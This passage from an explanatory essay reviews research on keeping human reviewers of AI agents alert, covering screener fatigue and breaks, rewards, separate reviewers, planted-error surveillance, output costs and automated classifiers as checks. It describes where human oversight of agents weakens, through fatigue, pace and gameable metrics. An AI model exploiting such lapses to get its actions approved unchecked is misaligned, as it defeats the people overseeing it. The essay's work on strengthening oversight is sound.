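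Ehsan and colleagues did not test whether one plan a week is enough to preserve the skill. A hospital could find out by timing these practice plans and having a colleague grade them without knowing who made them. It would need to time and grade some plans before introducing the AI, as a baseline.

### Breaks and the pace of work

European rules limit airport screeners to 20 minutes of continuous X-ray inspection, followed by a ten-minute break or a different task. In *Time on task and task load in visual inspection*, Buser, Schwaninger and colleagues (2023) tested a longer limit at an international airport for four months. They randomly assigned screeners to work for up to 60 minutes or to keep to about 20, and analysed results from 22 people in the first group and 19 in the second. The two groups detected almost the same share of planted weapons, 85.5% and 85.7%.

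Screeners in the first group could stop when they felt tired, and their sessions averaged about 35 minutes, so the trial doesn't show that a fixed hour is safe. Within these sessions, detection fell over time only when screeners had many images to inspect per minute, when they also worked faster. Buser and colleagues describe a 2016 airport study by Meuter and Lacherez that found the same pattern. When screeners inspected more than 5.4 images a minute, detection fell from 94% to 92% after 20 minutes and to 87% after 30, but it stayed level at a slower pace.

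These results suggest that an employer should limit the pace of review before imposing a strict timetable of breaks. They also suggest that Bainbridge's warning that attention lasts about half an hour may not apply to all review work. The warning was based on displays where little happened, whereas baggage screeners make a decision every few seconds, which may help them stay alert. Reviewers of AI agents may alternate between long waits and dense plans, so neither body of research fits their work exactly.

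Breaks can be worthwhile even if they don't improve detection. In *Why stop after 20 minutes?*, an experiment with a 60-minute simulated screening task, breaks had no effect on performance but reduced distress. Fatigue may also lead people to quit. Hudetz and Olive's *The “Bug-Free” Workforce* describes a March 2026 survey of 1,488 full-time workers in the United States. The researchers defined "AI brain fry" as mental exhaustion from using or overseeing AI beyond one's capacity. Of the workers who reported it, 34% intended to quit.

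Hudetz and Olive don't give the share among other workers, so the figure can't show how much the exhaustion added. People who already dislike their jobs may also be more likely to report exhaustion. The survey found 15% lower burnout among people who used AI to remove tedious tasks, which suggests the kind of work matters as well as the hours. An employer who automates the writing and leaves staff with only the checking may replace one tedious task with another.

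### Rewards and separate reviewers

Mitchell and colleagues want employers to reward careful review, drop output targets that discourage scrutiny, and keep the reviewer's job separate from the interests of whoever benefits from an approval. They cite no field trial of these measures. Laboratory research offers some support for rewards. *Graded prioritisation of targets in search* reports that people found rare targets faster and more accurately when rewards were unequal than when they were equal. But when rewards and rarity conflicted, rarity had the stronger effect. A bonus may therefore help, but not enough to make up for how rarely errors appear.

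Some airports already reward or penalise screeners according to their scores on planted images. This shows that employers can run such a scheme, but not that it makes screeners better at finding real weapons. There is also field evidence on the opposite incentive, pressure to produce more, from the software company that ordered its engineers to double their output. Reviews there became less thorough, though the target may not have been the cause.

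A reward based only on planted errors is also easy to exploit, because a reviewer who rejects everything will score 100%. The employer therefore has to count good work that the reviewer wrongly rejects as well. The airport in the 2025 study couldn't count wrong rejections from its records, because screeners rejected many bags for ordinary reasons such as oversized bottles.

Having a separate person review the work removes a conflict of interest, but that person may know less about it. A programmer who wants to finish a task has a reason to approve the agent's commands without checking them, and a colleague with no deadline might check more carefully. But a separate reviewer of a social worker's notes would not have been at the meeting. The Sepsis Watch nurses, who could check the patient's record, are a useful model for cases in between. An employer could compare the two arrangements by randomly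 assigning work to be reviewed by its author or by someone else, planting the same errors in both groups, and measuring how many errors reviewers catch and how many hours they spend.

### Surveillance and lost output

Planting errors and timing reviews are forms of workplace surveillance, as Mitchell and colleagues acknowledge. Managers can reuse the data to judge or dismiss people. Staff can also learn to satisfy a measure without reviewing carefully. For example, a reviewer who knows that managers time each review can leave the file open while doing something else. Mitchell and colleagues leave it to further research to weigh these risks against the benefits, which gives employers little help.

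The radiation study offers one workable compromise. Clinicians could see who had changed a treatment plan, when and why, but managers could not, and the hospital kept the records apart from performance measures. An employer could treat planted errors the same way, showing each reviewer their own score and managers only the team's. However, a team average can hide someone who misses half the errors, and people differ a lot. In the 2023 airport trial, differences between screeners explained far more of the variation in detection than time, pace and the other measured conditions combined. Showing managers individual scores is easier to justify where a missed error could kill, provided that staff know the rules in advance and managers wait until there are enough planted errors to judge from.

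Mitchell and colleagues don't estimate how much their measures would reduce output. If each of the 200 daily items takes two minutes, the review takes six hours and 40 minutes a day. The two planted errors take up four of those minutes. A ten-minute break after each full hour takes an hour a day, enough time for 30 reviews. Less output would be lost if reviewers switched to other useful work for those ten minutes. Planted errors would reduce output the least, so they are the better place to start, and the employer can also use them to check whether the review is worth its cost.

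### Will people adapt, or software take over?

Mitchell and colleagues consider the objection that people will get used to AI agents, as they got used to search engines. They reply that a search engine returns a page for the user to judge, while an agent acts and requires the user to authorise each step. This is a good reason to expect a harder adjustment. They also cite people's own reports of fading attention and a study of brain activity during essay writing, which is weak evidence about professionals after years of practice. People do adapt, but not always well. Some of the radiation staff invented exercises to keep their skills, while most became more complacent.

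Better explanations and records can help, but they won't solve the problem on their own, because even a clear explanation takes time to check. Mitchell and colleagues, who propose better interfaces, argue that no interface can make up for an exhausting shift or a reviewer's lack of subject knowledge.

Mitchell and colleagues are less convincing when they respond to the view that AI will eventually need no human oversight. They argue that nobody has demonstrated AI that reliable, that current rules require oversight, and that training on tired people's ratings could make models worse. But an imperfect automated check can still replace a person if it catches more than that person does and its drawbacks are acceptable. Claude Code's classifier met that standard in Anthropic's test with paid reviewers. Mitchell and colleagues allow for this, because their own list includes automatic checks before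 human review and software that watches for signs of a tired reviewer.

An employer who hands a check over to software still has to test the software, but this is much faster than testing a person. The 482 planted errors that take one reviewer 241 days could go through an automated check in a single batch, and again after every update. This only measures how well the software catches known kinds of error. To find new kinds, the employer still needs people who have time to examine a small sample and know the work well enough to do so without being told what to look for.
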